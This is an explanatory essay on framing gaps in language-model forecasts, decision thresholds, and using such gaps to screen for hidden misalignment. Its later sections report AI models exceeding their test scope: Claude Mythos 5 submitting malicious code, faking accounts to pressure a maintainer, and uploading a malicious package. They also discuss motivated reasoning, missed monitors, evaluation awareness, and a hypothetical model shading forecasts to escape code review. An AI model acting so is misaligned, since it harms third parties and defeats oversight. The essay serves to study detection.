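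A model could give 0.70 to one prompt and 0.55 to the other because it happened to reason differently in each conversation, even if the framing had no effect. If the gap remains after averaging over many conversations, the framing is a more likely cause. "No stable belief" would then be a poor description, because a model that reliably gives 0.70 to one prompt and 0.55 to the other has two stable estimates.

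Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They had models estimate the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, choose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captured all of the model's information about the patient, also knowing the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The decision did improve them in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of medical cases.

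Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis only slightly for the better models, by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions moved steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, and the other six were in between.

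The researchers also tested coherence with the expected evidence check, using one more fact about the patient as the condition. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A probability can guide a model's choices without being consistent with its other probabilities, which is another reason not to conclude from a framing gap that the model has no beliefs.

A similar experiment could test whether a framing gap affects what a model does. The researcher would offer the model a bet for $0.62 that pays $1 if the country holds an election and is refunded if the government survives. If the model buys the bet when told that the government has fallen but declines it when asked to suppose so, its choices reflect the different probabilities it gave. If it makes the same choice both times, the gap may affect only the probability it states.

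### Systems with several components

A forecasting product may use one component to follow the news and another to answer what-if questions. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that such components can each be coherent and still contradict each other. In one example, four models were each given a different sector and estimated the probability that it would produce the largest US stock market listing by an AI startup in 2026. Exactly one sector had to win, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to 2.50 because no model was given the whole list.

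In the main experiment, four models answered sets of related questions. Kotawala corrected each model's answers to make them coherent, and a program then randomly chose which model's answer to use for each question. Across 1,876 combinations, the assembled answers were inconsistent in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome could happen and in 33% of the sets about two events both happening. When four runs of a single model replaced the four models, 22% to 60% of the inconsistency remained. Stronger models reduced the average size of the inconsistency by 39% in the sets where exactly one outcome could happen, but 98% of those sets were still inconsistent.

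The experiment didn't include conditional probabilities, but the government example shows how they could be wrong in the same way. Suppose the component for facts and the component for scenarios both give the government a 0.40 chance of falling.

| Probability of | Facts component | Scenario component |
|---|---|---|
| a fall | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| a fall and an election | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| an election without a fall | 0.03 | 0.09 |
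| an election | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| an election, given a fall | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Each column is coherent, and both components give an election a probability of 0.31, so comparing their overall forecasts would not show any difference between them. A customer who asks how likely an election is if the government falls gets 0.55 from the scenario component. The government then falls, the facts component conditionalizes correctly, and the same customer gets 0.70. The product has a framing gap of 0.15 although neither component has broken any rule. Someone who could bet against both components before the fall would be guaranteed a profit of $0.06, the difference between 0.28 and 0.22.

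Moving the assembled answers to the nearest coherent set solved the problem in Kotawala's tests, whereas search failed to help on 20 of 30 sets. Having every component answer every question and averaging the results would also work, but it requires more forecasts. For a conditional forecast, the product should average the components' probabilities for "a fall" and for "a fall and an election" separately, then divide the second average by the first, which gives 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 here. Averaging the conditional probabilities directly could create a new inconsistency if the components disagreed about the chance of a fall.

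### A decision at 0.60

Suppose a foreign ministry has to decide whether to prepare an election observation mission as soon as the neighboring government falls. Preparing costs $600,000. It is worth $1 million if an election follows within three months and nothing otherwise. The ministry should prepare if the probability of an election is above 0.60, because the expected benefit then exceeds the cost.

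A formula in *Beliefs and Behavior* gives the same threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If failing to act costs r times as much as acting needlessly, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Here a needless mission costs $600,000 and a missed election costs a net $400,000, so r is 2/3 and the threshold is 0.60.

Preparing has an expected gain of $100,000 at a probability of 0.70 and an expected loss of $50,000 at 0.55. The ministry would therefore prepare if it used the factual prompt and wait if it used the suppositional one.

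The same gap would be harmless if preparing cost much less or much more.

| Cost of preparing | Threshold | Choice at 0.55 | Choice at 0.70 | Loss from following 0.70 if 0.55 is right | Loss from following 0.55 if 0.70 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.30 | Prepare | Prepare | $0 | $0 |
| $600,000 | 0.60 | Wait | Prepare | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $680,000 | 0.68 | Wait | Prepare | $130,000 | $20,000 |
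| $800,000 | 0.80 | Wait | Wait | $0 | $0 |

Even a small gap matters for a decision when the threshold lies between the two answers. If the right probability is one of the two answers or lies between them, choosing the wrong one can cost at most the gap times the amount at stake, or $150,000 here.

### Using the two answers

Asking a model both ways, as fact and as supposition, is useful when the first answer is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.30 and the model answers 0.70, only a gap of more than 0.40 would change the decision, so a second prompt adds little. Since nobody knows how large gaps usually are in current models, it seems sensible to ask again whenever the first answer is within 0.20 of the threshold. Asking both ways is also useful when an organization makes a plan under a supposition and will carry it out once the event happens.

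Averaging makes sense if the pair passes the checklist and there is no reason to trust one answer more. The average of 0.70 and 0.55 is 0.625. Whether or not the country holds an election, the average's Brier score is better than the mean of the two answers' scores by the square of half the gap, about 0.0056. It can still be worse than the better answer's score.

If the gap has a good explanation, the two answers are to different questions, and the ministry shouldn't average them. For example, if the factual prompt gives the date of the fall, the ministry should use that answer after a fall on that date, and add the date to the supposition when planning for one. The ministry also shouldn't average the answers if a test has found the fault. If the snowstorm test suggests anchoring, for instance, the factual answer deserves more weight.

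In the ministry's case, the average of 0.625 favors preparing, with an expected gain of $25,000. But the average is only 0.025 above the threshold, and each answer is 0.075 away from the average. The ministry's analyst should report both answers and the threshold instead of a single number, especially if the decision would be hard to reverse, and should look for other evidence. If the two answers are equally likely to be right, finding out which one is right would raise the expected gain to $50,000, so it would be worth paying human forecasters up to $25,000 to settle the question.

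A single number is also misleading if the answers to one prompt vary widely between runs, or if the model doesn't treat it as true that the government has fallen. Reporting "0.55 to 0.70" is more honest, as long as nobody reads it as a confidence interval, since the right probability may lie outside that range.

An automated system needs a rule for when to pass a decision to a person. The simplest rule is to do so whenever the decision threshold falls between the model's two answers. Kotawala recommends alert levels of 0.15 and 0.22, but these are for the distance between a set of answers and the nearest coherent set, so they don't carry over to framing gaps. The system should also apply the threshold itself instead of telling the model to act above 60%, because weaker models don't reliably follow such instructions.

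## Whether a gap can be evidence of hidden misalignment

A gap could be a mistake or a response to different information, as discussed above. It could also arise because a model distorts one of its answers to advance an aim. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, and the misalignment is hidden if the model behaves well whenever it predicts that someone will check.

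### Why a gap looks suspicious

A model with a hidden aim has reason to distort a forecast when somebody is about to act on it, because a small distortion can change what they do, just as a shift of 0.15 decides whether the ministry prepares its mission. In an exercise, where nobody will use the forecast, the model gains nothing by distorting it, and an accurate answer makes people trust the model more. "Suppose that the government has fallen" sounds like an exercise, while "The government has fallen" sounds like the start of a real decision, so a model that distorts only the forecasts people will act on would answer the two prompts differently.

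The government example is a poor test for hidden misalignment, because a model has no obvious interest in whether a country votes. Imagine a company that uses a model to write software. B is the company's decision to stop having people review the model's code, and A is a serious security failure within three months. The model gives A a probability of 0.30 when the company asks it to suppose B, but 0.10 when the company says that it has stopped the reviews. The company is more likely to leave the reviews off if the probability is low, so a model that wanted to work unobserved might well produce this gap of −0.20.

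However, the framing of a question is only weakly related to its stakes. The ministry based its plan on the suppositional answer, so a model acting to influence the plan would have distorted that answer. A model taking more care to avoid detection could give the same distorted probability under both framings, leaving no gap.

*Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, a March 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a test of whether smarter models would increasingly play down the danger from superintelligent AI, which could be a sign of self-interest. The post reports that GPT-4 instead acknowledged the risk more than GPT-3.5 did, and that Claude Sonnet put the chance of severe harm to humanity at roughly 30% to 50% if priorities didn't change.

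These were one person's chats, and Claude wouldn't give a number when the user tried again in a new session. It had also said that it based the estimate on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who worry about AI, so it may have been passing on their opinion. Even a careful version of the test would be hard to interpret. Nobody knows the right probability, so neither a low number nor a high one would show whether the answer was honest or correct. Measuring a framing gap partly avoids this problem because it compares two answers from the same model.

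### How much a gap changes the odds

Models without a hidden aim can also have gaps, from causes such as anchoring or doubt about the source. The Princeton students had a gap too, though they had nothing to gain from it. How strongly a gap indicates misalignment depends on how much more common gaps are in misaligned models than in aligned ones, which nobody has measured.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models are misaligned, and that 95% of misaligned models and 90% of aligned ones have a gap. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are misaligned and 95 of those have a gap. The other 1,900 are aligned, and 1,710 of them have one. The probability that a model with a gap is misaligned is therefore

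95 / (95 + 1,710) = 0.053

Finding a gap raises the probability that the model is misaligned from 5% to about 5.3%. The absence of a gap would be more informative, lowering the probability to 2.6%, since only 5 of the 195 models without a gap are misaligned. But this holds only if few misaligned models can hide a gap.

The same calculation is often easier in odds. A 5% suspicion is odds of 1 to 19. Finding a gap multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the rate of gaps in misaligned models divided by the rate in aligned ones. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A researcher would need evidence with a ratio of 19 to reach even odds.

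Gaps on different questions are not independent evidence of a hidden aim. If a model has a gap on each of 100 questions because it anchors, then a model that anchors on one will probably anchor on the other 99, so the hundredth gap adds almost nothing to the case. It would therefore be a serious mistake to multiply the odds by 1.06 a hundred times, which would raise the suspicion to over 90%.

### What would make a gap more telling

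A researcher needs a kind of gap that ordinary causes rarely produce. In the software example, it would have these features:

- **It appears mainly where the model has a stake.** The researcher asks the same pair of questions about code written by a human contractor. If the gap is −0.03 for the contractor's code and −0.20 for the model's own, most of the second gap needs another explanation.
- **It runs in the direction that serves the stake.** The researcher writes down the expected direction before seeing any answers. If the model wants the reviews to stay off, it should also give a *higher* probability under the factual framing to good results, such as the company saving money.
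- **It survives controls for anchoring and doubt.** A self-serving gap should remain, for example, when the background makes it nearly certain that the company will stop the reviews, which leaves anchoring little to distort.
- **It grows as the model becomes more convinced that the case is real.** A gap that is just as large in an obvious exercise isn't a response to the chance of influencing someone.

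If 40% of misaligned models and 2% of aligned ones had a gap with all four features, finding such a gap in a model would raise the probability that it is misaligned from 5% to 51%. These figures are invented too, but they show why controls are worth adding even if they make the test miss most misaligned models.

A gap could still have an innocent explanation. A company that actually stops reviewing a model's code has probably tested the model first, so learning that the reviews have stopped is a reason to expect fewer failures. The contractor question wouldn't reveal this if the model assumes that companies check contractors less carefully. The background in both prompts should therefore give the same reason for stopping the reviews, such as a budget cut.

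It is also hard to find out whether a model thinks a case is real. The obvious method is to ask it, but a security incident in 2026 shows that this can fail badly.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and had left internet access on. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

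In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had sincerely believed that, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding.

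Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. When a model works on a long task, it periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. For each version of the summary, they let Mythos 5 continue the task while another program simulated the results of its actions, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

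With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This experiment resembles the comparison between a fact and a supposition, but the researchers changed the status of the target. The model's answers changed with the target's status, while its actions stayed the same. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. That result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models, including Mythos 5.

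So if a model answers "yes" when asked whether a case is real, a researcher can't assume that this belief guided its forecast. The model may not have considered the question until the researcher asked it. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, its reasoning was often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because it always favored carrying on.

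### A difference that depends on the task

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes something similar in four incidents. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

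One of Anthropic's follow-up tests comes closer than anything else here to measuring a self-serving gap. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the original had received during the incident, one result at a time. The fresh copies, which had no unfinished task, were much more likely than the original to recognize that the results came from a real system. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the original had also read many hours of earlier material, some of which could have led it to an honest mistake. A forecasting experiment could use the same method by asking one copy of a model for a probability during a task that depends on the answer, and another copy for the same probability with no task.

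Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This change looks more like concealment than a gap in a forecast does, although the model answered such follow-up questions inconsistently.

But these investigations don't show a secret plan. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning probably came from a drive to complete tasks, though they say this is hard to establish. A researcher looking for self-serving forecasts should therefore count finishing the task as a possible stake. A model might underestimate the chance of a failure simply because a higher estimate would mean stopping work.

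If the suspicion is right, a misaligned model should also behave differently when it thinks a case is real. Making the case look more real barely changed what Mythos 5 did in either investigation, though in Anthropic's tests the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. A test that measured only the difference in behavior between real and simulated cases could therefore have missed one of the most serious alignment failures of the year.

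Reading the model's reasoning might not have caught it either. Anthropic tested new monitors that review written reasoning after the fact, and they missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the model had said.

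### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. It makes hidden misalignment harder to find because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

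Models don't always behave better when they recognize that a situation is fabricated. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It may have treated the situation as a game, in which case it could behave better or worse in a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behavior seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models say the same thing in real use.

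What a model writes about being tested gives only a lower bound on its awareness. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) also gave four models two transcripts at a time, one from an automated alignment test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time, but these models chose it between 1% and 14% of the time. When the program running the test revised each of its actions using feedback on how to make it more realistic, the figures rose to between 6% and 26%. The models could still usually identify the test, at least when asked to compare.

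A framing experiment is even less realistic. The two Keldovia prompts describe a fictional country and ask for a number without any sign that someone needs it. A model that distorts only forecasts with real consequences would have no reason to distort either answer, so finding no gap would be almost no evidence about its aims.

The researcher could make the factual prompt look real by adding a client's name, an email thread and a deadline. UK AISI did something like this for alignment tests, by imitating a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, and found that models suspected a test much less often. But if only the factual prompt contains these details, any of them could cause the gap. If both prompts contain them, the suppositional question also looks like part of a real decision, so the framing no longer separates exercises from decisions. A researcher looking for hidden aims therefore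 needs to vary how real the case seems as well as how the prompt presents B.

### Models that imitate stories about AI

A model could also give self-serving answers because it was trained on many stories in which an AI does. In *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, Mark Keavney suggests that models may misbehave in experiments partly because they learned from science fiction that AIs turn against their creators, and he proposes a test of this idea.

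His test would describe a language model that learns that its company will replace it with a newer model that doesn't share its values. The description and the instructions each come in two versions, which makes four prompts:

| | Dramatic language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| **Write a science fiction story** | Story told as a story | Story from plain facts |
| **Predict what will happen** | Prediction from a dramatic account | Prediction from plain facts |

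The researcher would count how often the model described in the answer misbehaves, for instance by sabotaging the replacement or copying itself to another computer. If dramatic language led to more misbehavior even when the prompt specified a realistic prediction, that would suggest patterns from fiction affect the answering model's reasoning about real situations.

Keavney has since run a preliminary experiment with ChatGPT and Claude, but a limited search did not find its results. Whatever the results, the experiment measures what one model predicts another will do, which may differ from what the first model would do itself. Dramatic language also isn't unique to fiction, since real office emails contain names, grudges and panic.

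A training experiment gives the idea some support. IFLScience reports that after Anthropic trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well, the model became less inclined to blackmail people or sabotage research in tests. The stories weren't about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. However, good examples could improve a model's behavior even if science fiction didn't contribute to the original problem.

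For the software company, this means that even if a gap appears only when an AI has a stake, and favors the AI, the model may have no stake of its own. "The company has stopped reviewing the AI's code" sounds like the start of a thriller, so the model may be imitating fiction. The researcher can test this by adapting Keavney's design, writing the factual and suppositional prompts in both plain and dramatic language. If the gap appears only in the dramatic pair, imitation is the more likely cause. Imitation would still be a problem for the company, because a distorted forecast is just as harmful whatever its cause.

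### Testing belief without asking

If a model's own account of its beliefs is unreliable, researchers need other evidence. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted false facts in models, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and developed tests of how deeply the models believed them.

They tested for three signs of a real belief. It should affect related tasks, so they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. It should survive a challenge, so they told the model that it had learned something false and had a second model argue with it over four turns. It should also look like other beliefs inside the model, so they used *linear probes*, simple programs that learn to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity.

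The researchers tried several ways of implanting 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B. When they put a fact in a carefully written prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure, and its internal activity differed from that for real knowledge. Training worked better. Another model wrote tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the false fact as true. After training on these, the model usually kept the belief when challenged and sometimes argued back. The method was less reliable for absurd claims. A model trained to believe in a different law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

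A factual prompt is like the weaker method, so a model may use B in its forecast without believing it. The same tests could show whether a model thinks a case is real. In the software example, a researcher could ask the model to draft the next message to the company's security staff and see whether it warns them about anything urgent. The draft would be indirect evidence of whether the model expects someone to read it. Probes might help too, but in Anthropic's investigation this kind of internal evidence only weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state.

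Researchers could also implant beliefs to make two prompts match when only one of them looks real. They could train a model on documents explaining that requests marked "K7" come from paying clients and requests marked "K4" come from test scripts. The documents shouldn't describe how models behave in either case. The researchers would then send the same questions with each mark.

Suppose the gap on the model's own code is −0.20 with "K7" and −0.03 with "K4", while the gap on a contractor's code is −0.03 with both. Then the model's belief that the case is real must be contributing to the gap, but only where the model has a stake. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on forecasts. Most outside researchers can't run it because it requires permission to train the model.

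### Whether a gap is worth screening for

The best argument for using gaps as a first screen is that a program can measure them on thousands of questions without access to the model's training or internal activity. Developers would benefit from another source of warnings, since Anthropic says its testing before release did not show that Mythos 5 had a problem this severe.

The best argument against it is that a screen saves no work if it flags nearly every model. With the invented figures for 2,000 models, the two kinds of screen compare as follows.

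| Result | Misaligned models | Aligned models | Chance that such a model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 95 | 1,710 | 5.3% |
| No gap | 5 | 190 | 2.6% |
| A gap with all four features | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| No such gap | 60 | 1,862 | 3.1% |

Developers who screened for any gap would have to investigate 1,805 models further. Requiring all four features would reduce that to a manageable 78, about half of them misaligned. This stricter screen would miss the other 60 misaligned models, so passing it should not reassure developers.

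The critics are right that a plain framing gap, though useful for checking a forecast, is nearly useless for detecting a hidden aim. The narrower version may be worth trying, because comparing the model's own code with a contractor's takes only two extra prompts per question. Whether it works depends on how often it flags models with a hidden aim and how often it flags ordinary ones. Researchers would have to measure these rates first, which they could do by training some models to pursue a known hidden aim and running the screen on both kinds, although a deliberately trained aim may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

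If a model failed the narrower screen, the next step would be to test what it does when it has something to gain. Mythos 5 gave mostly correct answers about the maintainer once it had enough information, so anyone who checked only its answers would have missed the attacks.
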